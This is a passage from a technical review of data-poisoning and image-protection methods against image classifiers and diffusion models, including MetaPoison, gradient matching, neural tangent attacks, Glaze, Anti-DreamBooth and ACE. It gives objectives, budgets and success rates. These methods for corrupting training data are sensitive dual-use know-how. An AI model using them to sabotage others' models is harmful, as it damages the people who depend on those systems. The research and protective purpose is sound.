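Here $w_0$ is the starting point, $\pi$ is the batch order, $w_T$ are the final weights, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the network gives the target image the wrong label the perturber chose. One unrolled run gives a single-sample estimate of this average. A perturber who keeps following the gradient of the same run fits the pixels to that run's starting point and batch order. In Huang and colleagues' tests of MetaPoison, the success rate rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at about 24.

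### MetaPoison

MetaPoison uses 24 surrogates at staggered stages of training. The first has barely started, and the last has trained for more than 20 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. In each round, Huang and colleagues copy a surrogate's weights $w_0$ and take two training steps on data that include the poisoned images:

$$w_1 = w_0 - \alpha\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p, w_0), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \alpha\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p, w_1)$$

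They compute the target image's loss at $w_2$ and differentiate it through both steps, back to the poisoned pixels. In practice they do this batch by batch through the whole dataset. Then they discard the copy and train the surrogate itself for one more epoch in the ordinary way. After doing this for all 24 surrogates, they average the losses, update the pixels once and clip the changes to the budget.

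The attack runs for 60 rounds. When a surrogate finishes its allotted epochs, it restarts from new random weights, so the attack keeps optimizing the poisons against new networks. Without these restarts, the average success rate over 100 training runs was 51% instead of 60%.

Two training steps are not enough to change the network's prediction for the target. The loss that Huang and colleagues use falls below zero once the network gives the target the wrong label. In one test, its average over the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 rounds and then stayed there, still above zero. But a trainer takes tens of thousands of steps, and small changes in the same direction add up. The poisons kept improving for up to 200 rounds even though the surrogate loss had stopped falling, so it is a poor guide to when to stop.

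Huang and colleagues put the computation at 5,760 forward and backward passes per poisoned image, and about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU) for 500 images. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) count it in epochs because each unrolled step also has to process clean images. Their total is about 8,900 epochs, enough to train about 45 networks for 200 epochs each.

To test the poisons, Huang and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target image the wrong label they had chosen. When they poisoned 1% of the training images (500 of 50,000), attacks succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. On ResNet20, a standard 20-layer network, 72% of attempts to have a bird labelled as a dog succeeded. Overall accuracy hardly changed unless they poisoned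 10% of the images, so someone who checks only accuracy would probably not notice the attack. Success varied a lot between target images, even within one class.

The poisons also transferred to other architectures. Those computed on ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on the other networks, but those computed on VGG13, an older design, did much worse on ResNet20. Large changes in the trainer's learning rate or batch size only somewhat reduced the success rate.

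Huang and colleagues ran a harder test on Google Cloud AutoML, which trains a classifier on uploaded images without revealing its architecture or training method. They used ResNet20 to poison dog images in CIFAR-10, uploaded the dataset, and trained two models for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded. This success rate is much lower than those on familiar networks, but it shows that the perturber doesn't need to know the trainer's model. The perturber still knew the rest of the training data.

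In practice, a perturber can't be sure that the trainer will collect every poisoned image. This seems a minor problem, because when Huang and colleagues poisoned 5,000 images together, 500 of them worked better than 500 poisoned on their own.

### The argument for short unrolls

The 2017 attack unrolled 60 to 200 steps, and unrolling a whole CIFAR-10 run would take about 80,000. Huang and colleagues defend stopping at two partly on grounds of accuracy. They cite a proof by Shaban and colleagues that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the unroll short shrinks exponentially with the number of steps unrolled, and a finding by Maclaurin and colleagues that numerical errors build up over a long unroll. A few steps should therefore capture most of the gradient, and the rest may mainly add noise.

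They also argue that a short unroll helps generalisation by limiting how closely the pixels can fit one training run. Using the exact gradient for one arbitrary starting point and batch order leads to overfitting.

In their experiment, one unrolled step produced worse poisons, two to nine steps did about equally well, and 12 steps did slightly better. Two steps therefore need the least computation of the settings that work, but these results don't show that longer unrolls generalise worse. The experiment stopped at 12 steps, and it kept the ensemble and the restarts, which may already prevent the overfitting that a short unroll is supposed to prevent.

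### Matching gradients

A single training step shows why a short unroll works at all. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient of the target image's loss and $g_p$ the training gradient from the poisoned images. A step of size $\alpha$ on the poisoned images changes the target's loss by approximately

$$L_{\text{adv}}(w - \alpha g_p) - L_{\text{adv}}(w) \approx -\alpha\, g_{\text{adv}}\cdot g_p$$

For gradients of a given length, the loss falls most when the two point in the same direction. Geiping and colleagues optimise this alignment directly and skip the unrolling. They take one network that has already been through ordinary training on clean data, hold its weights $w$ fixed, and choose perturbations $\delta_i$ that minimise

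$$\mathcal{B}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{adv}}\cdot g_p(\delta)}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_p(\delta)\|}, \qquad g_p(\delta) = \sum_i \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta_i, w)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. If the target's gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the poisons' gradient is $(4, 3)$, the cosine is $24/25$ and $\mathcal{B}$ is 0.04. Making the poisons' gradient ten times longer does not change $\mathcal{B}$. Geiping and colleagues chose a measure that doesn't depend on length because gradients vary so much in length during training that no set of poisons could match them throughout.

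Each update differentiates the weight gradient once with respect to the pixels. It uses only the poisoned images and one set of weights, so the perturber doesn't need the rest of the trainer's data.

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, ordinary gradient descent on the poisoned data also lowers the target's loss. Continued alignment is a strong assumption, since they optimise it at only one set of weights. But when they trained a new ResNet-18 on poisoned data, the average alignment stayed positive throughout, whereas on clean data it was positive only in the first phase.

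Many trainers randomly shift, crop and flip their images, which can disrupt a perturbation. With a budget of 16 brightness levels and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when trainers did this. Geiping and colleagues then applied the same random changes while computing the poisons and differentiated through those changes, which raised the rate to 91%. They used only one surrogate, and the trainers' networks started from new random weights, so a single surrogate doesn't always lead to overfitting, although this budget was twice MetaPoison's.

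In a comparison by its developers, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18, and MetaPoison 42.5%. With a stricter budget of 8 levels, gradient matching succeeded in 45% of 100 cases on ResNet-18, the architecture also used to compute the poisons, but in only 8% on VGG11. Computing the poisons on an ensemble of six networks, two from each of three architectures, raised the rate on VGG11 to 35%.

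The method needs little enough computation to work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels, and the attack worked on new ResNet-18 networks 80% of the time. Computing the poisons took less than four GPU-hours, whereas they estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days. Google Cloud AutoML was harder to attack. Even with 0.1% of the images poisoned and changes of up to 32 levels, the wrong label ranked first in only one of five runs, though it was in the top five every time.

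Filters that look for unusual examples did little better than guessing, because these poisons are spread out like clean images. Only differentially private training helped, which limits each example's influence and adds noise to the gradients. Using it to get the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

### Replacing training with a formula

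Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, avoid unrolling by replacing the training run with a formula. Their goal is to make a whole dataset useless for training, so by default they perturb every image while leaving the labels correct. In the supplement to *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, they explain that as a network gets wider, its trained version comes closer to a first-order approximation around its starting weights. In the limit of infinite width, the average prediction on validation images after training for time $t$ is

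$$\bar f(t) = K_{\text{val,tr}}\,K_{\text{tr,tr}}^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta K_{\text{tr,tr}}\,t}\right)Y$$

where $Y$ holds the training labels. The matrices hold a similarity score for each pair of images, called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one image changes the prediction for the other.

Suppose the only training image has label 1, and its similarity is 2 with itself and 1 with a validation image. At $\eta t = 0.5$, the prediction for the validation image is $\tfrac12(1 - e^{-1}) \approx 0.32$, and after long training it approaches 0.5. Both similarities are differentiable with respect to the training image's pixels, so the perturber can run PGD on the validation loss without training anything. The formula also averages over random starting weights, which MetaPoison can only sample with its surrogates.

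Yuan and Wu modelled a small convolutional network of infinite width and allowed pixel changes of up to 8 levels out of 255. They then trained real networks with quite different architectures on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images. The accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from 92% to 33% at the best setting of $t$, and that of DenseNet121, a deeper network, fell from 93% to 38%. Computing the perturbations took five hours, compared with five to seven days for Deep Confuse, an earlier attack that trains a second network to generate them.

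Setting $t$ to infinity, which corresponds to a fully converged network, made the attack much weaker, and ResNet-18 still reached 81% accuracy. People usually stop training long before convergence, so a perturbation designed for a converged network takes effect too late.

The matrix calculations require a lot of computation for large datasets, so Yuan and Wu split CIFAR-10 into blocks of 4,000 images and solved each block separately. Smaller blocks ran faster but reduced accuracy less. In a related test with a fully connected surrogate, ResNet-18's accuracy was 90% when each image was perturbed on its own, 50% with blocks of 1,000, and 40% with blocks of 4,000. The attack therefore depends on coordinating perturbations across many images. It also depends on perturbing nearly all the training images. When the trainer also had clean images, the network could learn from them and accuracy did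 not fall much.

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) reviewed how the neural tangent attack has since performed. They trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by each of eight methods. The neural tangent attack reduced accuracy to 55%, but five of the others reduced it further. The most effective, error-minimising noise, reduced it to 31% by making images so easy to fit that the network has little left to learn from them. Deep Confuse also outperformed the neural tangent attack, the reverse of what Yuan and Wu had found. Hapuarachchi and Xiong warn that the ranking depends heavily on the dataset and the network.

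Trainers can also undo most of the protection through adversarial training, which means making small changes to each image to raise the network's loss and training on the altered images. A VGG19 network trained this way reached 83% accuracy on data protected by the neural tangent attack, against about 85% on clean data. Converting images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEGs also weakens the protection. Hapuarachchi and Xiong found that logistic regression could fit 99.8% of the perturbed training images but only 48% of the clean ones. This suggests that the perturbations add a simple pattern for each class, which a trainer could look for.

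### Lowering overall accuracy with a few poisons

The 2017 attack was mainly aimed at a harder version of this goal, in which the perturber controls only a small share of the data and tries to lower overall accuracy. MetaPoison does poorly at this. When Huang and colleagues changed its objective to the average loss on held-out images, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, return to the implicit gradient, which they compute with conjugate gradients. They apply the formula at the current weights, although it is exact only at a minimum. They train a generator, a second network that turns clean images into poisoned ones, instead of optimising each poisoned image, and the classifier takes 20 training steps for every generator update. This lets them produce thousands of poisons together. The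 labels stay correct, and the generator starts out trained to reproduce its input, which helps keep the poisons close to normal images.

Adding 3% poisoned images to CIFAR-10 lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%. A version of MetaPoison adapted to the same goal lowered it only to 92.90%.

Lu and colleagues also reran the 2017 back-gradient attack with 3% poison on the full MNIST training data instead of 1,000 images. A convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.13% to 99.02%, and computing the poisons took 2,153 hours, or about three months. In a separate test on two digits, the same percentage of poison did less damage as the training set grew, so small training sets can make an attack look stronger than it is.

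Their 2023 attack, Gradient Cancelling, avoids differentiating through training. As Engstrom and colleagues describe it, the attacker first looks for weights that classify badly but are close to those from clean training, then designs poisons whose gradient cancels the clean data's gradient at those weights, so that training can converge to them.

Engstrom and colleagues computed the gradient through the whole training run, using REPLAY and a training routine they had chosen for its metasmoothness. They replaced 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) with poisons. The poisons started as ordinary images, and the attacker could change both their pixels and their labels. Pixel values had to stay in the valid range, but there was no perturbation budget, so a poison did not have to resemble its original. A label could be spread over several classes as long as the proportions added up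 to one. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm but not the test images.

Each update of the poisons used new starting weights and a new batch order. Every gradient was exact for its own training run, but no run was repeated, so the poisons had little chance to fit the random details of any one run. This addresses overfitting without shortening the unroll.

The poison cut the deep network's accuracy from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table lists this result with the others on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues ran the first three tests on ResNet-18, and Engstrom and colleagues ran the rest on ResNet-9.

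| Attack | Poison | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 3% added | 94.95% | 94.79% |
| MetaPoison, adapted | 3% added | 94.95% | 92.90% |
| Implicit gradient with generator | 3% added | 94.95% | 89.41% |
| Gradient Cancelling | 2.5% replaced | 92.4% | about 91% |
| Gradient through all of training | 2.5% replaced | 92.4% | 78% |
| The same poisons, standard training routine | 2.5% replaced | 92.8% | 82.6% |

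Engstrom and colleagues describe this as an order-of-magnitude improvement over the best earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling. But Lu and colleagues had reported a larger drop for that attack, a difference that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to their rule requiring valid pixel values. The 14-point drop that Engstrom and colleagues achieved is also only about two and a half times the 5.5 points that Lu and colleagues reported in 2022, though the networks and the rules for the poisons differed. It is still a large advance, and most of the damage carried over to the standard routine.

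The 2017 suggestion that deep networks may resist a small share of poison therefore looks wrong as a general claim. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that some deep networks are harder to poison than simple models. On MNIST, the implicit-gradient attack lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.5 for a three-layer network and 1.1 for a convolutional network. But depth did not help on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 lost more accuracy than a small convolutional network. The 2025 attack also put no limit on how strange the poisoned images or labels could look, so a filter might catch many of them.

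### Why the goal affects the length of the unroll

Changing the label a network assigns to one image takes only a small change in what the network has learned. Few clean examples have much influence on that prediction, so poisoned examples that steadily push it in one direction can eventually change it while the network otherwise works normally. Unrolling two training steps or aligning two gradients is enough to find such examples.

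When an attack aims to lower overall accuracy, the clean data directly counteracts the poisons. The clean training images resemble the validation images, so each clean batch moves the weights back towards classifying the validation images correctly. A two-step unroll mostly measures the damage before this correction, while the gradient through the whole run includes it. Huang and colleagues offer a related explanation for MetaPoison's weak results. They suggest that a loss over all the held-out images places many more constraints on the poisons than a loss on one image.

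The experiments fit this account but don't isolate the effect of unroll length. MetaPoison kept the labels correct and the pixel changes small, while Engstrom and colleagues restricted neither. Lu and colleagues made a closer comparison, with both attacks using 3% poison on the same network. The two-step unroll did less than half the damage of the implicit gradient, but it also took less time to compute, 108 hours against 162.

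The conflict largely disappears if the perturber controls all the training data, because there are no clean batches to undo the damage. This helps explain how Yuan and Wu reduced accuracy to 33% with small pixel changes and correct labels, without unrolling. People protecting their own photographs are in a similar position, unless the trainer finds older, unaltered ones.

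## Perturbing images without differentiating through training

Someone protecting their photographs against personalisation has to choose perturbations $\delta$ so that a trainer who fine-tunes a diffusion model on $x+\delta$ ends up with weights $\theta^*$ that produce poor images of that person. In principle, they could differentiate through training to find $\delta$, as Muñoz-González and colleagues did against classifiers. Most image-protection methods instead optimise an objective whose gradient the perturber can compute while holding the weights fixed.

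### The two parts of the outer gradient

A perturber's goal $A$ can depend on the perturbation in two ways, directly and through the trained weights. The chain rule separates them:

$$\frac{dA}{d\delta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial A}{\partial \delta}}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta A}_{\text{term through the weights}}$$

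If the goal is poor generated images, the direct term is zero. The trainer generates a picture by giving the fine-tuned model a prompt and random noise. The perturbed photographs are not inputs at this stage, so they can affect the picture only through the weights, as with most of the classifiers in the 2017 attack.

Van Le and colleagues first state a goal of this kind for Anti-DreamBooth. They want the fine-tuned model to have a high noise-prediction loss on the *clean* photographs:

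$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(\theta^*;\, x_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{DB}}(\theta;\, x_i+\delta_i)$$

The clean photographs don't change with $\delta$, so the whole gradient passes through $\theta^*$. But the algorithms they go on to use, like many others, put the perturbed photograph inside the loss and treat the weights as constants:

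$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(\theta;\, x+\delta), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed}$$

Now the direct term is the only one left. An ordinary backward pass through the network gives its gradient, and PGD does the rest.

The two gradients can point in opposite directions. Suppose a generator has a single weight $\theta$ and always draws one pixel of brightness $\theta$. The weight starts at 0, and fine-tuning on a pixel of brightness $x'$ moves it 90% of the way to $x'$, so it ends at $0.9x'$. The real photograph has brightness 1, so without protection the model draws 0.9. The perturber may change the photograph's brightness by 0.1 and wants the drawing to be as far from 1 as possible.

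A perturber who raises the loss at the starting weight, $\tfrac12(0-x')^2$, will brighten the photograph, say to 1.1. This raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.605, but the fine-tuned model then draws 0.99, a nearly perfect copy. Darkening the photograph to 0.9 lowers the starting loss but makes the model draw 0.81. At the clean photograph, the gradient of the real goal, $\tfrac12(\theta^*-1)^2$, is $(0.9-1)\times0.9 = -0.09$, so darkening increases it, while the gradient of the starting loss is $+1$.

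Real networks are much more complicated than this, and raising the substitute loss often does spoil their pictures.

### PhotoGuard: no training at all

The direct term is the correct gradient when no model is being trained. For example, someone might give an existing model a photograph of two men watching a tennis match and ask it to put them at a wedding. The photograph is an input to a model with fixed weights, so a perturbation that spoils the edit is an adversarial example rather than poison.

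Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, designed a tool for this case, known as PhotoGuard. It has two versions. The *encoder attack* moves the photograph's latent towards that of another picture, such as a plain grey one:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\big\|_2^2$$

The *diffusion attack* tries to make the finished edit come out grey. Writing $f$ for the whole editing process, it solves

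$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\big\|_2^2$$

Differentiating $f$ also requires unrolling, but through denoising steps that all use the same weights. Even so, the full calculation ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so Salman and colleagues differentiated through only a few steps. *MIRAGE* (2026), a later paper on protecting images from editing, links this computational demand to a shift towards exploiting the encoder.

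With a budget of 16/255, they compared 60 edits of protected photographs with the same edits of the originals. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, was 0.75 when the protection was random noise, 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.50 with the diffusion attack. In the wedding example, the model still followed the prompt under the encoder attack, so the men appeared in wedding suits, but with visible flaws. With the diffusion attack, the suits disappeared too.

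### AdvDM: a frozen generator

Textual inversion personalises a generator without changing its weights. The trainer invents a new word for the subject or style and adjusts only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvDM mainly to protect paintings against this technique.

They aim to make a protected painting improbable under the model. A diffusion model's probability for a picture is too hard to compute, but its training loss comes from a bound on the negative logarithm of that probability. So they raise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(\theta;\,x+\delta)$ instead, with $\theta$ fixed at the original model's weights. They take 40 steps of 1/255 each and draw new random noise and a new noise level at every step, so the errors of the single-draw gradients partly cancel.

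AdvDM's gradient still omits the perturbation's effect on the new word's trained embedding. This probably matters less than it would with DreamBooth, because the embedding is tiny compared with the network, and adjusting it can't change how the network itself responds to the perturbed pixels.

A comparison in Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, supports that view. Their tool, also called Mist, combines AdvDM's loss with an encoder attack aimed at a target picture $y$:

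$$\max_{\delta}\; w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(\theta;\,x+\delta) - \big\|\mathcal{E}(y)-\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\big\|_2$$

They tested the two parts separately and together on Van Gogh paintings, with a budget of 17/255. After each fine-tuning run they generated 50 pictures and measured *precision*, roughly the share that resemble the original paintings. Lower precision means better protection:

| Objective | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
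|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Loss only | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Encoder only | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Both, $w = 10^3$ | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Both, $w = 10^4$ (default) | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Raising the loss protected the paintings almost completely when the generator stayed frozen, but much less well when DreamBooth changed its weights. Liang and Wu point out that DreamBooth usually leaves the encoder unchanged, and they argue that this makes the encoder a better target. Their evidence that it is a better target is thin, because the gap between 0.38 and 0.26 is six pictures out of 50, and the encoder attack also did worse against DreamBooth than against textual inversion. The default attack, which combines both objectives, did worse against textual inversion than either objective alone, and they suspect that the two partly interfere with each other.

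(*DCT-Shield* (2025) also sorts protection methods into encoder attacks and diffusion attacks. It counts AdvDM as a mixture of both, although AdvDM's objective contains only the noise-prediction loss.)

### Glaze: a frozen encoder

An encoder attack can survive fine-tuning because the diffusion network receives only latents, never pixels. If a perturbed picture $x+\delta$ had exactly the same latent as another picture $y$, training on $x+\delta$ would be identical to training on $y$ at every step, for any learning rate or random seed, as long as the trainer used the same encoder and left it frozen. The perturber would in effect have replaced the training picture with $y$, while people still saw the original.

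This is how an encoder attack can poison a model without a gradient through training. The perturber chooses what the model should learn from by choosing $y$, and then only has to match latents. But a small budget moves the latent only part of the way toward the target, and the perturber has to guess which $y$ would do the most harm.

The choice of target strongly affects how well the attack works. Liang and Wu tried four targets against DreamBooth, using only the encoder attack. A photograph of a building reduced precision to zero, a plain black image left it at 0.28, and their default target, a dense pattern made from the word "MIST", left it at 0.26. High-contrast targets generally did more damage.

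In *GLAZE*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) present a tool, Glaze, that targets style specifically, to protect artists from people who fine-tune a model on their work to imitate it. Earlier tools of this kind, designed against facial recognition, shift all of a picture's features at once. Shan and colleagues argue that this wastes the perturbation budget on features such as the position of a tree, because artists want to protect only their style and don't mind a model learning to draw trees.

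Nobody has a formula for style, so they isolate it by example. Glaze first picks a target style $T$ that is fairly different from the artist's own. It ranks candidate styles by how far their average features lie from the artist's, and picks at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles. It then uses an image model to redraw the artwork in that style, for instance as an oil painting by Van Gogh. The redrawn version, $\Omega(x,T)$, has the same subject and composition as the original, so the main difference between their features should be style. Finally, Glaze looks for a perturbation that gives the original the features of the redrawn version:

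$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the image model's feature extractor, which in a latent diffusion model is typically the encoder. The second term penalises changes only when their perceived size exceeds the budget $p$. An artist should use the same target style for all their work, so that the trainer's model consistently connects the artist's name with the wrong style.

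Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on the work of four living artists and 195 historical ones by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion for 3,000 steps on each artist's pictures and asking artists to judge the imitations. For the living artists, the judges rated the protection successful 94% of the time, compared with under 5% when the trainer had used unprotected art. When artists could protect only a quarter of their online work, 87% still rated the protection a success. These ratings are subjective, as is the harm that Glaze is meant to prevent. The main tests also assumed that the artist and the trainer used the same feature extractor.

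### Anti-DreamBooth: alternating between weights and pixels

Anti-DreamBooth deals with a harder case, in which DreamBooth changes the generator's weights. Van Le and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the fixed weights at which to raise the loss. The simpler one fine-tunes a surrogate model on a few clean photographs of the person and then runs 100 PGD steps against it. The surrogate has therefore already learned the person's appearance from clean photographs, whereas the real trainer's model will be fine-tuned only on perturbed ones.

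Their main method, called ASPL, therefore alternates between training and perturbing. It keeps a surrogate with weights $\theta$, which start as those of the original model, and repeats three steps:

1. Copy $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and fine-tune the copy on clean reference photographs of the person.
2. Hold $\theta'$ fixed, and use PGD to update $\delta$ so that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(\theta';\,x+\delta)$ rises.
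3. Fine-tune $\theta$ on the newly perturbed photographs, using the full DreamBooth loss.

The surrogate learns from perturbed photographs in the third step, so later pixel updates depend on weights that earlier perturbations helped to produce. However, this does not solve the bilevel problem, because the second step still uses only the direct term. It treats $\theta'$ as a constant and leaves out how a change to the pixels would alter the next round of fine-tuning.

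The missing derivative is easiest to write for a single training step. If the trainer updates the weights to $\theta_+ = \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DB}}(\theta;\,x+\delta)$, then the loss on the clean photograph changes with the pixels at the rate

$$-\eta\,\big(\nabla_\delta\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DB}}(\theta;\,x+\delta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(\theta_+;\,x)$$

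The back-gradient recursion adds up this same product of a mixed second derivative and a weight gradient over every training step. ASPL computes neither this product nor its sum over later steps. MetaCloak and other later methods include part of what ASPL omits.

The omission affects the direction of the pixel updates as well as their size. For a training step on the perturbed photographs to raise the loss on clean ones, the two training gradients should point in opposite directions. Raising the loss on the perturbed photographs may make their gradient longer, but it doesn't control its direction.

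Leaving out the term through the weights could be harmless if the perturber's real goal were a high loss on the perturbed photographs. At an exact minimum of the loss that the perturber is raising, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero, so this term disappears. Alternation would then be a reasonable way to find photographs that stay hard to fit after training. But a photograph can be hard to fit because of its fine texture, while the model still learns the face well.

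*Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* similarly criticizes these methods. Mist computes its perturbations on a single snapshot of the model, taken before fine-tuning, and the targeted version of ASPL uses a series of snapshots. Neither accounts for later weight updates, so further training can easily dilute the perturbations' effect.

### What Anti-DreamBooth achieved

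Van Le and colleagues tested their methods on 50 people from each of two collections of celebrity photographs, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. For each person, they used four photographs as the clean reference set and perturbed four others, with a budget of 0.05 on normalised pixel values. They then ran DreamBooth on the perturbed photographs for 1,000 steps and generated 30 pictures per prompt. The table shows how often a detector found no face in these pictures (higher means better protection) and how similar the detected faces were to the real person (lower means better protection).

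| Method | VGGFace2, no face | VGGFace2, similarity | CelebA-HQ, no face | CelebA-HQ, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.68 |
| Fixed surrogate | 56% | 0.33 | 34% | 0.48 |
| ASPL | 63% | 0.33 | 31% | 0.50 |
| ASPL with a target | 7% | 0.57 | 6% | 0.64 |

Both untargeted methods clearly degraded the generated pictures. In a separate study, 40 people judged the quality of pictures generated from VGGFace2 photographs, in sets of six. The average number rated good per set fell from 4.7 to 0.4 when ASPL had protected the training photographs. The protection also worked when the trainer used LoRA, and when the trainer used a newer version of Stable Diffusion than the perturber.

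Van Le and colleagues conclude that ASPL works better because it imitates the real trainer more closely, but the table supports this only for VGGFace2. On CelebA-HQ, the simpler method with a fixed surrogate did slightly better on both face measures, although ASPL was slightly ahead on two measures of picture quality. Training the surrogate on perturbed photographs therefore added little here, and most of the damage came from raising the loss at fixed weights.

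The protection depends heavily on how many of the training photographs the perturber controls. With four perturbed photographs, the detector found no face in 63% of the VGGFace2 pictures. Replacing one of the four with a clean photograph reduced this to 50%, replacing two to 29%, and replacing three to 8%, about the same as with no protection.

The targeted version pulls the model's output for every photograph towards the same target picture. Van Le and colleagues tried it because untargeted perturbations might teach the model different errors that cancel out. It hardly worked, and they dropped it.

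### Why training doesn't undo the damage

These results need explaining, because the trainer lowers the same loss that the perturber raised, on the same photographs, so successful training should remove the loss that the perturber added.

*Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (Zheng, Liang and Wu, 2023; ICLR 2025) proposes that the model learns a general correction to its predictions, which lowers the training loss on the perturbed photographs. On this account, the model then applies the same correction when it generates new pictures, which have no perturbation to correct.

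A simplified model makes the argument clearer. Suppose that fine-tuning can only add a constant $b$ to the network's noise predictions. Before fine-tuning, the network makes an error $e_i$ on each perturbed photograph and no error on clean ones. The squared loss is lowest when the constant cancels the average error:

$$b = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If four photographs all have an error of 1, the model learns $b=-1$ and fits them perfectly. But on a clean picture it is wrong by $-1$, the reverse of the original error. If the four errors are $1, -1, 1, -1$, the best constant is zero, and the model learns nothing harmful. With 20 independent errors of the same typical size, the average would be about 22% as large as each one.

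So a perturber should give every photograph the same error. The method that Zheng and colleagues developed, ACE (short for "attacking with consistent errors"), pulls the network's prediction towards one fixed pattern $\mathcal{T}$ for every photograph. In terms of noise prediction, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z'_t, t, c) - \mathcal{T}\big\|_2^2$$

Here $z'_t$ is the perturbed photograph's latent with noise added. The correct prediction is random noise, which averages to zero. If the network predicts something close to $\mathcal{T}$ for every photograph, its average error is also close to $\mathcal{T}$. ACE uses the latent of a busy, high-contrast pattern for $\mathcal{T}$, so that the learned correction will be ugly. Like ASPL, ACE alternates between fine-tuning a surrogate and updating the pixels, and leaves out the same derivative.

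To check the explanation, they compared the original model's error on a perturbed photograph with the fine-tuned model's error on the clean version. Their printed formulas for these errors give single numbers, but the comparison uses whole patterns of 64 × 64 × 4 values. For ACE, the cosine similarity between the two patterns was $-0.30$, where $-1$ would be an exact reversal. Two unrelated random patterns of that size would typically have a cosine similarity of about $\pm 0.01$, but neighbouring values in real patterns are not independent, so larger values are more likely to occur by chance.

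This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove the explanation. A cosine of $-0.30$ means that the reversed pattern accounts for only about 9% of the squared size of the fine-tuned model's error. The comparison also doesn't test whether the reversed pattern ruins the pictures. Zheng and colleagues present the explanation as an informal hypothesis.

Their other experiments give it mixed support. They used a budget of only 4/255 and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with LoRA on 20 photographs of each person. The detector found faces in none of the pictures generated under ACE and in 67% of those generated under ASPL. A variant called ACE+ adds an encoder attack aimed at the same pattern, so it should also produce a shared error. Yet the detector found faces in 93% of its pictures, even though they scored worse than ACE's on an automatic measure. On that measure, ASPL also did slightly more damage than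 basic ACE, both for faces and for paintings. When 1,304 artists compared pictures produced under ACE and ASPL, they chose ACE's as the worse one in 55% of cases.

The results also depend strongly on the pattern. Replacing the repeated motif with a different one, at higher contrast, raised the measure of damage to paintings from 41 to 77. Choosing a shared target isn't enough, since at a budget of 4/255 targeted ASPL failed with every target that Zheng and colleagues tried, including the one that worked for ACE. They report that the code for targeted ASPL adds the target to an untargeted objective and applies it to a partly denoised latent, whereas ACE applies the target directly to the network's prediction and has no other objective.

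If the explanation is right, ACE gets some of the benefit of differentiating through training with less computation. Geiping and colleagues made poisons for classifiers reinforce each other by aligning their training gradients with a chosen direction. ACE doesn't use training gradients to choose the pixels, but the photographs should still push the weights in similar directions because ACE gives them all the same error.

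### Nightshade: poisoning large-scale training

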